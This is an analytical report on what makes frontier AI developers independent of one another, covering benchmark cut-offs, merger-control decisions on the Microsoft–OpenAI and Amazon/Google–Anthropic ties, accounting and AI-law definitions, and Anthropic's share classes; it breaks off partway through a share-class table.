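# When Do Two AI Labs Count as Separate? Defining Independence Among Frontier AI Developers

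## What is being counted, and what independence could mean

A frontier AI developer is an organisation that trains general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, at or near the best measured capability. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* credits "a handful of companies and research labs" with the most powerful systems. People who worry about a few organisations controlling advanced AI would like a firmer number, but the developers have so many ties to each other that they are hard to count. Anthropic, for example, was founded by former OpenAI executives, and according to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025), it had sizable investments from Google and Amazon by November 2025, with another $15 billion newly announced from Microsoft and Nvidia. Google also trains models that compete with Anthropic's. Whether the two count as fully separate developers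 depends on the purpose of the count.

People mostly count separate AI labs as a rough measure of how reversible the current arrangements are. Suppose one developer releases a model with a dangerous flaw, or its chief executive starts using the model to grab power. How many other organisations could refuse to go along, find and correct the flaw, or take over the work if that developer had to stop? If none could, everyone would have to live with one company's mistake. Counting companies is much easier than assessing these abilities directly, but the count is only as good as the assumption that each company on the list could do these things by itself.

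A high count isn't obviously good. The economic case for many developers is the ordinary case for competition. Meyers and Bourreau (2025), in *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI*, argue that rivalry keeps AI cheap, good and widely available and gives developers a reason to keep innovating. They add that competition authorities think they acted too late in some older digital markets, which one or two companies now dominate. The economic case for few developers rests on scale, particularly in compute, the chips and data-centre capacity used to train and run models. *Competition Notions in the World of AI*, an unfinished draft, explains that the running cost of compute depends mainly on how many chips a company buys and much less on how long they are switched on, so a developer with many varied users, whose requests spread out over the day, pays less per user. It can also buy in bulk.

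The disagreement about safety depends on which of two probabilities matters more. Suppose each of $n$ developers independently has probability $p$ of making some serious mistake. The chance that all of them make it is $p^n$, and the chance that at least one does is $1-(1-p)^n$. With $p = 0.1$, going from one developer to five cuts the first chance from 10% to 0.001% and raises the second from 10% to 41%. So more developers are better if one sound developer can prevent the harm (by refusing to help with a power grab, for instance), and fewer are better if one careless developer can cause it (by releasing a model that helps somebody build a weapon). Those who favour few developers can add that $p$ probably rises with $n$, since a developer with many close rivals has less time for testing, and that five parties reach an agreement more easily than fifteen.

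Both formulas assume that the mistakes are independent. If all five developers always erred together, both chances would be 10%, the same as with one developer. Dependence therefore removes both the protection and the extra danger that come from having more developers. Most real cases lie somewhere between one developer and five separate ones. One way to express where a case lies is an effective number, which is the number of fully independent developers that would give the same result.

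### Where the frontier ends

One has to decide which developers to count before asking whether any two are independent, and the list depends heavily on the cut-off.

The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index that averages a model's results on tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general ability, weighting the four categories equally. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the suite as primarily text-based and in English, so it may underrate a lab whose models perform best in Chinese. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on version 5.0.1 of the index, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 60, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). Three developers, all American, are within five points of the leading score if the leader is included, but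 only two are within three points.

Chinese labs make the list only under a much looser rule. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026) reported that when Artificial Analysis launched version 5 of its Intelligence Index in late October, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, and the best models from DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 32 each. Including Moonshot therefore requires a margin of 12 points below the leader, and including DeepSeek and Z.ai requires 26.

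But these gaps depend heavily on the choice of tests. On the previous version of the index, according to the same report, the best open model was 3 points behind the leader instead of 12. (An open model, or open-weight model, is one whose trained parameters anybody can download. Moonshot had promised the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro but had not yet released them.) The new version put 60% of the weight on private questions or hidden answers, which are harder for developers to train for, and gave more weight to long practical tasks. A five-point rule would have kept a Chinese lab on the list under the old tests and removed it under the new ones, even though no model had got worse. The new tests are probably a better guide to real capability because they are harder to train for, which is why Artificial Analysis introduced them, but the removal would still reflect a change in measurement rather than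 any change at Moonshot.

The gap looks smaller when measured in months. Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points. The leading open-weight models are largely Chinese. Mozilla, which makes Firefox and advocates open models, estimated a gap of about 4.4 months using different data, the length of task a model can complete, as Tom's Hardware reported in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026).

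Epoch AI's four-month lag doesn't match the trend in a separate Epoch AI analysis, which finds that the top score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points take about seven months. The four-month figure presumably comes from the dates on which closed models reached each score, and the frontier moves in jumps while the trend line is smooth. A rule of "no more than six months behind" would therefore include the best Chinese lab if the lag is four months and exclude it if the lag is seven. The lag also depends on the skill. In a test of cyber capabilities from October 2026, Epoch AI puts the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind. All of these lags are for the best open-weight model at a given moment, so they place one Chinese lab near the frontier but give little information about the second or third.

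The table lists each developer that appears in at least one of the 2026 rankings, along with its parent company or body. Scores from different months come from different versions of the index, so only scores from the same month are comparable.

| Developer | Parent | Score of best model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | 65 (November) |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit | 62 (November) |
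| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | 60 (November) |
| Moonshot AI | None | 46 (October) |
| DeepSeek | High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund | 32 (October) |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | None | 32 (October) |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | SpaceX | 54 (July) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta Platforms | 51 (July) |
| Alibaba (Qwen models) | Alibaba Group | On another scale only |

Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* counted the leading AI companies using the Arena leaderboard, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer and the votes are converted into ratings on the scale used in chess. In March 2026 four companies were within 25 points of each other: Anthropic at 1,503, xAI at 1,495, Google at 1,494 and OpenAI at 1,481. The report also places Alibaba (1,449) and DeepSeek (1,424) in the "top tier", which makes six. On this scale, Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means winning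 about 53% of the time, and its 79-point lead over DeepSeek means winning about 61%. Arena's voters therefore rate all six fairly close together, and it is hard to see why a line should fall after the fourth company or after the sixth.

Four months later, Artificial Analysis also counted six developers, but a different six, using a score above 50 as its threshold. *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot AI, SpaceXAI, Z.ai and Meta, and notes that only Anthropic and OpenAI would have qualified in early June. Google is not on the list, although it had been nine points off the lead in Stanford's count in March and was third on the Artificial Analysis index again by November. Google could still refuse, correct or replace another developer that summer, but its best released model scored 50 or lower in the week of the count.

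Counts like these, taken on a single day with a fixed threshold, mostly reflect release schedules. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 held the top place on its index for roughly a year from March 2023, while the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Counting every lab that was within reach of the leader at any time in the past several months would give a steadier result.

The right width also depends on the purpose. A lab six months behind is good enough to replace a developer that has to stop, because customers were content with models of that quality half a year earlier. But that lab may not help at all if the leader uses its lead to do something irreversible, so the short list is better for that purpose. Test scores also leave out size. A company can match a rival's model without being able to serve the rival's users, and Epoch AI estimates that the six leading Chinese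 AI firms together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. An alternative is to count by compute, and Epoch publishes figures for five leading labs. But its *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* warns that developers rarely disclose which chips they have, and that many estimates are substantially uncertain, especially those for Meta and Google DeepMind.

No regulator, standards body or research institute appears to have published an agreed definition of an independent frontier developer. *Inclusion*, Epoch AI's page on how it selects companies for its database, states that there are "currently no formal criteria for selection" and that staff gave priority to companies near the frontier or of great commercial importance. The Stanford and Artificial Analysis counts are based on numbers, but those numbers measure only models, so no score would change if Alphabet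 bought Anthropic and left its models alone.

### Four meanings of independence

Some vocabulary of companies first. A share is a slice of a company. It normally carries a claim on the profits and a vote, and shareholders use their votes to elect the board, the group of directors who can appoint and dismiss the chief executive. The claim and the vote can come apart: a non-voting share carries a claim on profits and no vote. Owning a large part of a company is therefore different from having control of it, which means the power to determine its decisions, whatever share of the profits one owns. (Competition law has its own tests for control.)

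Calling two developers independent could mean at least four things. The four cases below illustrate them with two invented companies, Alder and Birch, which both train frontier models. In each case, the companies fail one test of independence and pass the other three.

*Decision independence* means that no outside party can order or block the developer's choices about training and release. Suppose a ministry has the legal power to stop any release by Alder or Birch. The ministry owns no shares in either company and supplies nothing to them. Each company trains its own models from scratch in its own data centres, and neither profits from the other's success. They still do not count as separate in their decisions, because one official can stop both from releasing a model.

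Now suppose there is no ministry, and both companies rent all their compute from the same cloud provider, a company like Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The price is fixed, and the contract gives the provider no say over what its customers train or release. Then the provider goes bankrupt, nobody else has enough chips to spare, and both developers drop out of the frontier in the same month. Nobody was giving them orders, and they competed in earnest until then, but they lacked *operating independence*, the ability to stay at the frontier if any one partner withdrew.

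*Incentive independence* means that neither the developer nor those who control it profit from a rival's success. Suppose Alder owns 30% of Birch in non-voting shares. Alder cannot tell Birch what to do, and if it sold the shares, Birch would carry on as before, with the same chips and its own models. But Alder loses a little on those shares whenever it takes a customer from Birch, and it would also lose money by publishing a serious flaw that its engineers found in Birch's model. Whether a stake of this size changes how managers act is a contested empirical question.

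The last meaning is *technical independence*. A developer has it if its models do not derive from a rival's and do not share their errors to an unusual degree. The obvious way to lose it is distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. Suppose Alder trained its latest model on a large amount of text that users of Birch's model had posted online. Alder did this to save money and could have trained its model without that text. The companies have no contract with each other, no shareholding and no common supplier. Still, the two models may have the same blind spots, so that a trick that gets past one model's safeguards also works on the other, and a customer who checks Birch's answers against Alder's learns less than they think.

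These meanings roughly match the reasons for counting. A developer needs decision independence to refuse. It needs operating independence to replace another developer that has failed, because otherwise the same cause may bring down both. To correct another's mistake, it must be able to see the mistake, which is hard if its own model makes the same one, and it must have no financial reason to keep quiet. So there is no single right count. Someone worried about a government ordering every lab to do the same thing can ignore distillation, for example, while shareholders don't matter to the risk of one flaw running through every model.

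Unlike the companies in the examples, real ones are usually tied in several ways at once. Meyers and Bourreau list five roles that the largest cloud providers can play: they sell compute to AI developers, offer the developers' models to customers, invest in the developers, compete with them by training their own models, and use AI heavily in their other products. A cloud provider can therefore be both a partner and a rival to the same developer, as Google is to Anthropic. This mixture is called "coopetition", and *Competition Notions in the World of AI* describes it as the industry's dominant business model. Selling compute can affect operating independence. Investing can affect incentives, and also decisions if the shares come with votes or a board seat.

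How much this matters in practice is disputed. Meyers and Bourreau judged in June 2025 that the big cloud providers' influence had been positive for competition on balance, with limited evidence that it had unduly constrained developers' choices. Amazon and Microsoft supported the project behind the paper, though Meyers and Bourreau say the views are theirs alone. The unfinished draft is warier. It describes how free cloud credits, or fees for moving data out, could lock in a young company, but says such behaviour has not been widely observed so far. The lack of evidence counts for less here than it usually would, because a power to withdraw compute or block a release can shape decisions without being used, leaving no incident for an investigator to find. Meyers and Bourreau also mention that some developers increasingly depend on other companies' large models, which bears on technical independence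 and is separate from their reliance on the cloud.

### Acting alike without being tied

Two developers can make the same choices without being one developer, so watching what they do is not enough to tell whether they are separate. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower AI development, and he committed Anthropic to embedding evaluators from outside the company. The Indian news agency ANI reported that month that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the frontier needed pacing and pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators.

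As far as the public exchange shows, Altman could have declined to make the pledge and can still go back on it, so this agreement doesn't make the two labs a single actor, even if it looks that way from a distance. A developer is dependent when it couldn't act differently even if it wanted to, and agreement shows only what it wants. Two independent developers that read the same evidence, or face the same angry legislators, may well reach the same view, and failing to do so would hardly reflect well on their judgement.

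Open rivalry does not prove that two companies are independent either. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claimed a lead of 5.5 points over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. Such a comparison is expected from competitors, and it suggests that the September pledge had not weakened competition for customers. But two brands with a common owner also advertise against each other. Stronger evidence comes from cases in which a developer wanted one thing, a partner or government with some hold over it wanted another, and it is clear who got their way. Such cases are rare, so most of the evidence on independence concerns powers, such as votes, contracts and legal orders, and less of it concerns conduct.

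An agreement can turn into dependence over time. If OpenAI and Anthropic set up a joint body that could halt a training run at either company, and neither could leave it, both would lose decision independence, and by that definition the number of separate labs would fall by one. Some people who want AI development to slow down would welcome that.

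## How laws and competition authorities decide whether two companies are one

Merger law has a procedure for deciding when two companies have stopped being separate. A competition authority can review a deal only if it is a merger, so before considering any harm, the authority must decide whether two enterprises have, in the UK statute's words, "ceased to be distinct". Accountants must similarly decide which companies' losses belong in the same accounts, and legislators writing a law for large AI developers must decide whose revenue counts toward a developer's size.

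Lawmakers and competition authorities designed these tests for purposes other than counting frontier labs. A merger authority cares mainly about prices, quality and choice, and it usually looks at one investor and one company it invested in. But the tests are fairly precise, and the authorities that apply them can demand contracts and internal messages that outsiders never see.

### From influence to majority control

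The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers in the UK, recognises three levels of control. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) defines material influence as the ability to materially influence a company's policy, and de facto control as the ability to determine that policy. "Policy" means the company's behaviour in the market, including its strategic direction. Legal control generally means more than 50% of the votes, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026*, a handbook for lawyers. A rise from one level to the next can count as a new merger, which was important in OpenAI's case.

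The table puts the main European tests in rough order, from the loosest to the strictest.

| Test | What one company must have over the other | Shares or votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| UK material influence | The ability to influence its policy materially | Generally above 25%, possibly 15% or less |
| German competitively significant influence | Any link that gives such influence | No minimum (a 25% stake is a merger in itself) |
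| EU decisive influence | The possibility of determining its strategic decisions, or of vetoing them | No minimum |
| UK de facto control | The ability to determine its policy | Less than a majority |
| Majority control | Most of the votes | Above 50% |

The UK's 25% figure comes from the rule that British companies need 75% of the votes cast to pass a "special resolution", such as a change to the company's constitution, so anybody with more than 25% can block one. A smaller holder can have the same power if other shareholders don't vote. If only 70% of all votes are cast, a shareholder with 20% of all votes has 20/70, or about 29%, of those cast. This is one reason why, as Chambers' *Merger Control 2025* notes, a holding of 15% can be enough, and in exceptional cases even less.

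Shares, board seats, loans and supply contracts can all confer material influence over a company. An investor can also influence a company without threatening it. According to a footnote in the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the authority may also consider whether a company would be less willing to pursue some strategies because it expected them to cause conflict with the investor.

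The outcome of such a flexible test is hard to predict. When the CMA proposed new guidance in June 2025, the law firm Clifford Chance objected that the draft allowed for influence with a shareholding below 15% without specifying when. The CMA has since updated its guidance, and according to the law firm Ashurst, the government announced in October 2025 that it would consult on changing the legislation.

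EU law sets a higher threshold. The EU Merger Regulation defines control as rights, contracts or other means that confer "the possibility of exercising decisive influence" on a company. In the European Commission's practice, a shareholder who can single-handedly veto strategic decisions, such as the budget, the business plan or the choice of senior managers, can have decisive influence. The CMA, by contrast, treats a right to veto proposed policies as an example of influence rather than control. The same veto could therefore count as control under EU law but not as de facto control under UK law.

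A veto over training or release is enough to end a developer's decision independence. Somebody could hold such a veto even if nobody has de facto control of the developer in the UK sense.

### Part-ownership and shared directors in the United States

American law largely avoids the question of whether two companies are one. Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main merger statute, forbids a company to acquire "the whole or any part" of another's shares where the purchase may substantially lessen competition. The section sets no minimum stake, requires no proof of control, and allows challenges long after the purchase. In 1957 the Supreme Court held that the chemical company du Pont had violated section 7 through a 23% stake in General Motors bought some four decades earlier. The section exempts investors who buy shares solely for investment and don't use them to reduce competition.

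Section 7 applies to purchases of non-voting shares, but companies don't normally have to notify the authorities of them in advance, because the law that requires advance notice of large deals covers voting shares.

Section 8 of the Clayton Act forbids the same person to be a director or officer of two competing corporations above a certain size, with exceptions where the competing sales are small. An ownership test would not detect this kind of link. The authorities don't have to prove any harm. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study from the Federal Trade Commission (one of the two US competition authorities), notes that one person sat on the boards of Microsoft and OpenAI at the same time for over three years. That person was the investor Reid Hoffman, who left OpenAI's board in March 2023. The staff drew no legal conclusion, and it is debatable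 whether the two companies were competitors for most of that period. Microsoft later had a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent. Observers hear the same plans as directors, but Section 8 mentions only directors and officers.

### What accountants count

Under US accounting rules, a company that holds roughly 20% to 50% of another's votes normally has "significant influence" over it and uses the equity method, which means it reports its share of the other company's profit or loss in its own results. Suppose Alder, one of the two invented developers from earlier, owns 30% of Birch and holds 30% of its votes. If Birch loses $10 billion, Alder reports $3 billion of that loss. If Alder held more than 50% of the votes, it would normally consolidate Birch, adding all of Birch's revenue, costs and debts to its own as if the two were one company.

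Some businesses are structured so that voting rights don't show who is in charge. Accountants call such a business a variable-interest entity. A company must consolidate the entity if it has the power to direct the activities that most affect the entity's economic performance and also stands to bear losses or receive benefits that could be significant to the entity.

This rule is useful here because it treats power and financial exposure as separate conditions and requires both for consolidation. An investor that has put in billions and would lose them if the developer failed does not consolidate the developer unless it also directs the activities that matter most. Separate accounts are therefore some evidence that the investor lacks that power, but no evidence of incentive independence. Use of the equity method is evidence against incentive independence, since an investor that reports a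 share of a rival's profit gains when the rival does well.

### How AI laws count developers

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI safety, puts its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers". To qualify, a developer must have trained, or started to train, a model using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and, "together with its affiliates", must have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, that it controls, or that is under common control with it.

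Suppose Alder has annual revenue of $300 million, and a parent company with $400 million of its own revenue holds all of Alder's shares. Their combined revenue of $700 million is above the $500 million threshold, so Alder counts as large. If the same company held only 30% of Alder, in non-voting shares, it would probably not be an affiliate, and Alder would be $200 million below the threshold, even though its models and any danger from them would be the same.

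Whether two companies are affiliates therefore depends largely on "control", which SB 53 doesn't define. Microsoft was not OpenAI's affiliate in early 2025 if control means a majority of votes, but it was if control includes everything that the UK calls material influence. The definition made no difference to OpenAI, whose own revenue of about $3.5 billion in 2024 was far over the threshold. It matters for a lab with an expensive model and few customers, which might pass the threshold only if a rich backer's revenue is counted. Even when their revenue is added together, two affiliates that each train a frontier model remain separate developers, each with its own duties. The rule therefore measures resources rather than how many people could refuse to release a model.

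The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for training frontier models. Counting only a developer's own spending avoids the argument about affiliates, but a group could spend $60 million through each of two subsidiaries without either meeting the threshold. Amendments agreed with the governor later replaced the spending test with a revenue test like California's. The June version also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model cost more than $5 million in compute. Legislators have rarely made a rule depend on whether one model was derived from another, which is the central question in technical independence.

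The EU's AI Act places its duties on the "provider" of a model. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that alters another company's model becomes the provider of a new model if the change uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original took $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, a change that uses more than $10^{25}$ qualifies. A company that doesn't know the original figure compares its compute with a third of the relevant legal threshold instead.

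The rule allocates responsibility, and using it to count independent labs would be a mistake. Under EU law, a developer that took a rival's open model and trained it further with 40% of the original compute would be a separate provider. But its model would still derive from the rival's and would probably share many of its blind spots.

### Microsoft and OpenAI under three authorities

Three European authorities have examined Microsoft's ties to OpenAI, and none treated the ties as a merger it could act on, though their reasons differed.

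The German authority decided first, on 23 September 2023, and published a case summary that November (Bundeskartellamt, 2023). The Bundeskartellamt's *Cooperation between Microsoft and OpenAI currently not subject to merger control* concludes that Microsoft's link to OpenAI counted as a merger under German law, for which competitively significant influence is enough. Microsoft had gained that influence in 2019, or in 2021 at the latest, but this created no duty to notify because OpenAI's activities in Germany were not substantial until 2023. Microsoft's multi-billion-dollar investment of January 2023 might have created a new duty if it had deepened the existing influence, but the authority concluded that it had not.

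The German authority found that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but that the companies had no duty to notify it of the relationship. It added that the ordinary rules on agreements between companies applied to their cooperation, because competition law did not treat the two as affiliated at the time. Those rules can prohibit separate companies from agreeing on prices, but they do not apply to a single company setting its own.

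The European Commission applied the stricter EU test. *Microsoft's $13 billion deal with OpenAI falls short of a takeover* (Stolton, 2024) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission had decided against a formal investigation because Microsoft did not control OpenAI's direction. The Commission published no reasoning, so readers cannot tell how close it thought the case was.

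The CMA's inquiry produced by far the most evidence. It began on 8 December 2023, after the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and he returned four days later. During those four days, Microsoft announced that it was hiring him and offered a job to any OpenAI employee who wanted one, and a large majority of the staff threatened to accept. The CMA believed that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, and it investigated whether that influence had become de facto control.

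Altman's dismissal looks like one of the rare open conflicts between a developer and its partner. Microsoft got its way, but the staff wanted the same outcome, so it is hard to tell how much Microsoft's influence mattered. The CMA found that the board had given Microsoft less than an hour's notice, and that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support. But the employees had organised their own petition, and Microsoft's indirect say in the choice of the new board was not decisive. The CMA concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events". That seems fair, although it leaves open whether the staff's threat to leave would have worked if Microsoft had not offered them jobs.

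The CMA then went through three possible sources of control.

Microsoft had invested over $13 billion in OpenAI and was its largest investor, but it could not appoint a director, and its vetoes were mostly those any financial investor might ask for. The CMA still saw instances where Microsoft had used this position to exert considerable influence. In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from a group that included Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia, which made it less dependent on Microsoft's money.

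Microsoft had been OpenAI's only supplier of compute for years. In January 2025 the companies agreed that Microsoft would have a right of first refusal on new capacity, and that OpenAI could buy elsewhere whatever Microsoft declined to supply, except for the service through which other businesses call its models. The CMA still thought that compute gave Microsoft a high degree of influence over OpenAI.

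*Intellectual property.* Microsoft held an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology, and OpenAI discussed some of its commercial plans with Microsoft. In early 2023 OpenAI raised a possible collaboration with a software company that competed with a Microsoft product, but the collaboration did not go ahead. OpenAI did go ahead with a deal to put ChatGPT features into Apple's devices, which Microsoft cited as evidence of OpenAI's independence. But the CMA read the documents as showing that Microsoft seemed content with the deal, so it does not show whether OpenAI could act against Microsoft's wishes. ChatGPT Enterprise is better evidence of independence because, according to Microsoft, it directly targeted Microsoft's own business customers.

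The two companies' own statements to the CMA should be read with care. OpenAI first said that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control over it. In September 2024 it sent a very different submission, which listed five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft had used them as leverage (the published decision redacts the details). OpenAI wanted looser terms from Microsoft around that time, so it had a reason to stress its dependence. Microsoft acknowledged that it had held material influence since 2019, but it risked little by doing so because the CMA could no longer review a step taken in 2019.

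The CMA found that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but could not determine its commercial policy. It based this particularly on recent changes that had made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft for compute, which Microsoft had announced only six weeks before the decision. The finding therefore applies to the relationship in March 2025 and doesn't settle what the CMA would have concluded about it in 2023. The CMA's official case page, *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), shows that the CMA formally launched the inquiry on 4 March 2025, after fifteen months of preliminary work, and reached its decision on 5 March. The page lists no further action beyond publication of the full text.

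The decision also concerns commercial policy, which overlaps only partly with choices about training and release. The CMA describes OpenAI as deciding which models to develop and what research to pursue. That is somewhat reassuring about the risk of a single person steering two labs' research, but less so about who gets access to the results.

### Influence that arrives too early to review

The German and UK cases show a problem with using merger decisions as evidence. An investor typically gains influence over an AI developer when the developer is young, badly needs money and sells very little. At that point the developer is too small to fall under merger law or too obscure to attract an authority's attention. In 2019 the CMA's staff saw no reason to investigate Microsoft's first investment, of $1 billion, because OpenAI had no commercial products in the UK. By the time the developer becomes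 important, the UK time limit of four months from the merger, or from when the material facts become public, has long passed, and an authority can act only if the investor gains a higher level of control.

If a competition authority cannot review a deal, that does not show that the companies remain independent. In an extreme case, Microsoft took on almost all the employees of Inflection AI, a developer with its own models and chatbot, in March 2024. The Bundeskartellamt's *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024) reports that the authority concluded it had no jurisdiction over the deal because Inflection's German operations were only minor.

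US law has less of this problem because section 7 of the Clayton Act has no comparable cut-off, as the du Pont case showed. But a US authority would have to show that a stake would probably harm competition, and a stake can matter for safety without doing so.

### Anthropic's two largest cloud investors

Amazon and Google both hold non-voting investments in Anthropic and supply it with compute. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed both relationships in 2024 and found that neither was a merger it could investigate further. Only the Google finding is evidence about independence, because the CMA concluded that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic. In Amazon's case, the CMA found that the deal did not meet the turnover or share of supply tests, so it did not have to decide whether Amazon had material influence.

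The CMA never decided whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) records that Amazon invested $4 billion in notes that could convert into non-voting shares, and had rights to consult with and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues. The CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* adds that Amazon had a right to hear first of any possible change of control over Anthropic, so that it could make a counteroffer. The CMA considered that agreements and rights of these kinds could in principle contribute to material influence. But it had jurisdiction only if Anthropic's UK turnover exceeded £70 million or the two companies together had 25% or more of the UK supply of some product or service. The CMA found that neither condition was met, so the case ended there.

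The CMA did reach a conclusion in the Google case, finding that the available evidence did not indicate that Google could exercise material influence over Anthropic. Google had non-voting shares, loans convertible into more of them, a compute contract, a distribution contract and consultation rights, but no votes and no board seat. The CMA noted that other investors had the same or similar consultation rights, which counted against giving Google's much weight. Both supply contracts were non-exclusive, unlike Microsoft's original arrangement with OpenAI. The CMA also reviewed a significant volume of internal documents before reaching its conclusion.

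The CMA's finding is the best European evidence for decision independence, because the relationship between Google and Anthropic fell below even the CMA's loosest test. However, the CMA looked only at Google, so it did not consider whether Google and Amazon, which have similar rights and a shared interest in Anthropic's value, could do together what neither could do alone. Its test was also not designed to detect whether Google's shares in Anthropic weaken Google's incentive to compete with it.

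The CMA learned of Google's consultation rights almost by accident in April 2024, during the Amazon inquiry. The rights were in a side letter first signed in October 2022. Anyone judging the relationship from public information before April 2024 would have missed them.

### What the FTC's staff found in the contracts

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Alphabet (Google's parent) to hand over information about their three partnerships. It did not have to claim that any of them was a merger or broke the law. The staff study of January 2025 describes the contracts' terms up to September 2024. To protect confidential information, the staff often wrote of "at least one" partnership without naming it. This seriously limits the study's usefulness for counting labs, because readers can learn that a term existed but not always which companies it bound.

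The partnership term most relevant to decision independence concerns model releases. In at least one partnership, the developer effectively had to keep the models on its partner's cloud on par with those it sold directly, so it could not launch a new model itself before launching it there. This limits where and when the developer can release a model but doesn't let the partner block the release. Counting votes and board seats would not reveal this constraint. At least one partnership also gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions.

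Other terms affect whether a cloud company could correct or replace its partner. The FTC found that the partnerships could give cloud companies access to technical details of the developers' models and training methods, and that at least one allowed employees of one company to work inside the other. One document described an embedded employee as "the primary vehicle" for passing on know-how. The FTC also quotes Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, who claimed in November 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights, people, compute and data to continue the work by itself.

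If Nadella was right, Microsoft could have provided a replacement based on OpenAI's technology if OpenAI had failed. But because the replacement would have started from OpenAI's own models, Microsoft would have been a poor source of independent checks on them.

The study also contains evidence that an investment can lower the number of independent frontier labs by making the investor less keen to build its own, even if the lab it invests in stays entirely independent. Executives at one cloud company agreed in a meeting that it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI when the company had already invested in its partner. Another cloud company, or possibly the same one, saw its partnership as a stopgap until its own model became competitive. If an investor never builds a lab because of its investment, no merger test would detect the loss, because merger tests look only at companies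 that exist.

FTC staff stated that the study was not a formal legal or economic analysis and did not assess whether anybody had broken the law. The study is therefore better evidence of what partners could do than of what they did. Staff also noted that the cloud companies had used their consultation and control rights to varying degrees.

### Do the partnerships help?

The strongest defence of these arrangements is that there would be fewer labs without them. Training a frontier model costs more than almost any young company could raise without a backer that owns data centres. Meyers and Bourreau argue that the large cloud companies have significantly lowered the barriers to entry for AI developers. They also warn against judging the sector by market shares at a single moment, and give more weight to how often radical innovations occur and whether small firms can attract investment. After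 the CMA closed its case, an Amazon spokesperson likewise said that by investing in Anthropic the company was "helping to spur entry and competition", according to The Independent's *Competition regulator clears Amazon’s partnership with AI firm Anthropic*.

The defence is persuasive about how many labs exist but weaker on whether they can act separately. Meyers and Bourreau themselves see possible future harm if lock-in proves substantial or if platforms that are now fairly open become closed. They also find that the big cloud companies together seem to win an even larger share of business from AI developers than from ordinary cloud customers, which they call a potential concern.

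The law firm BCLP's *Where Dependence Sits* (2026) argues that a formally separate company can still depend deeply on another. It contrasts OpenAI, which is bound to Microsoft largely by contract, with Anthropic, which kept its intellectual property but builds models around particular suppliers' chips. Moving a family of models to different chips takes a lot of engineering and may reduce performance. The article argues that contractual dependence is easier to escape, since companies can renegotiate a licence but "deeply embedded technical dependencies cannot be unwound merely by negotiation". If that is right, Anthropic could find its dependence harder to escape than OpenAI would, even though the CMA found it free of Google's influence.

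The article offers an argument but no measurements. BCLP also notes that Anthropic runs its work on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, which should make it easier to survive the loss of any one of them. How much easier depends on how quickly Anthropic could shift its work and whether the remaining suppliers had spare capacity. A merger authority has little reason to investigate this, because a supplier can be indispensable to a company without wanting to direct it.

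## What company filings show about who owns and who controls OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2024 the CMA had to ask for the terms on which Amazon and Google had invested in Anthropic. The main terms have been public since October 2026, when Anthropic filed a prospectus, the document an American company must publish before it sells shares to the public. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. A prospectus is better evidence of ownership than a press release because investors can sue if it is materially false, although the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, doesn't vouch for its accuracy. Before the filing, outsiders were partly guessing about ownership. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon did not disclose what percentage of Anthropic it owned.

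### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic separates rights to profits from voting rights more thoroughly than most companies do. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus as first filed, describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Yes | One per share |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires one |
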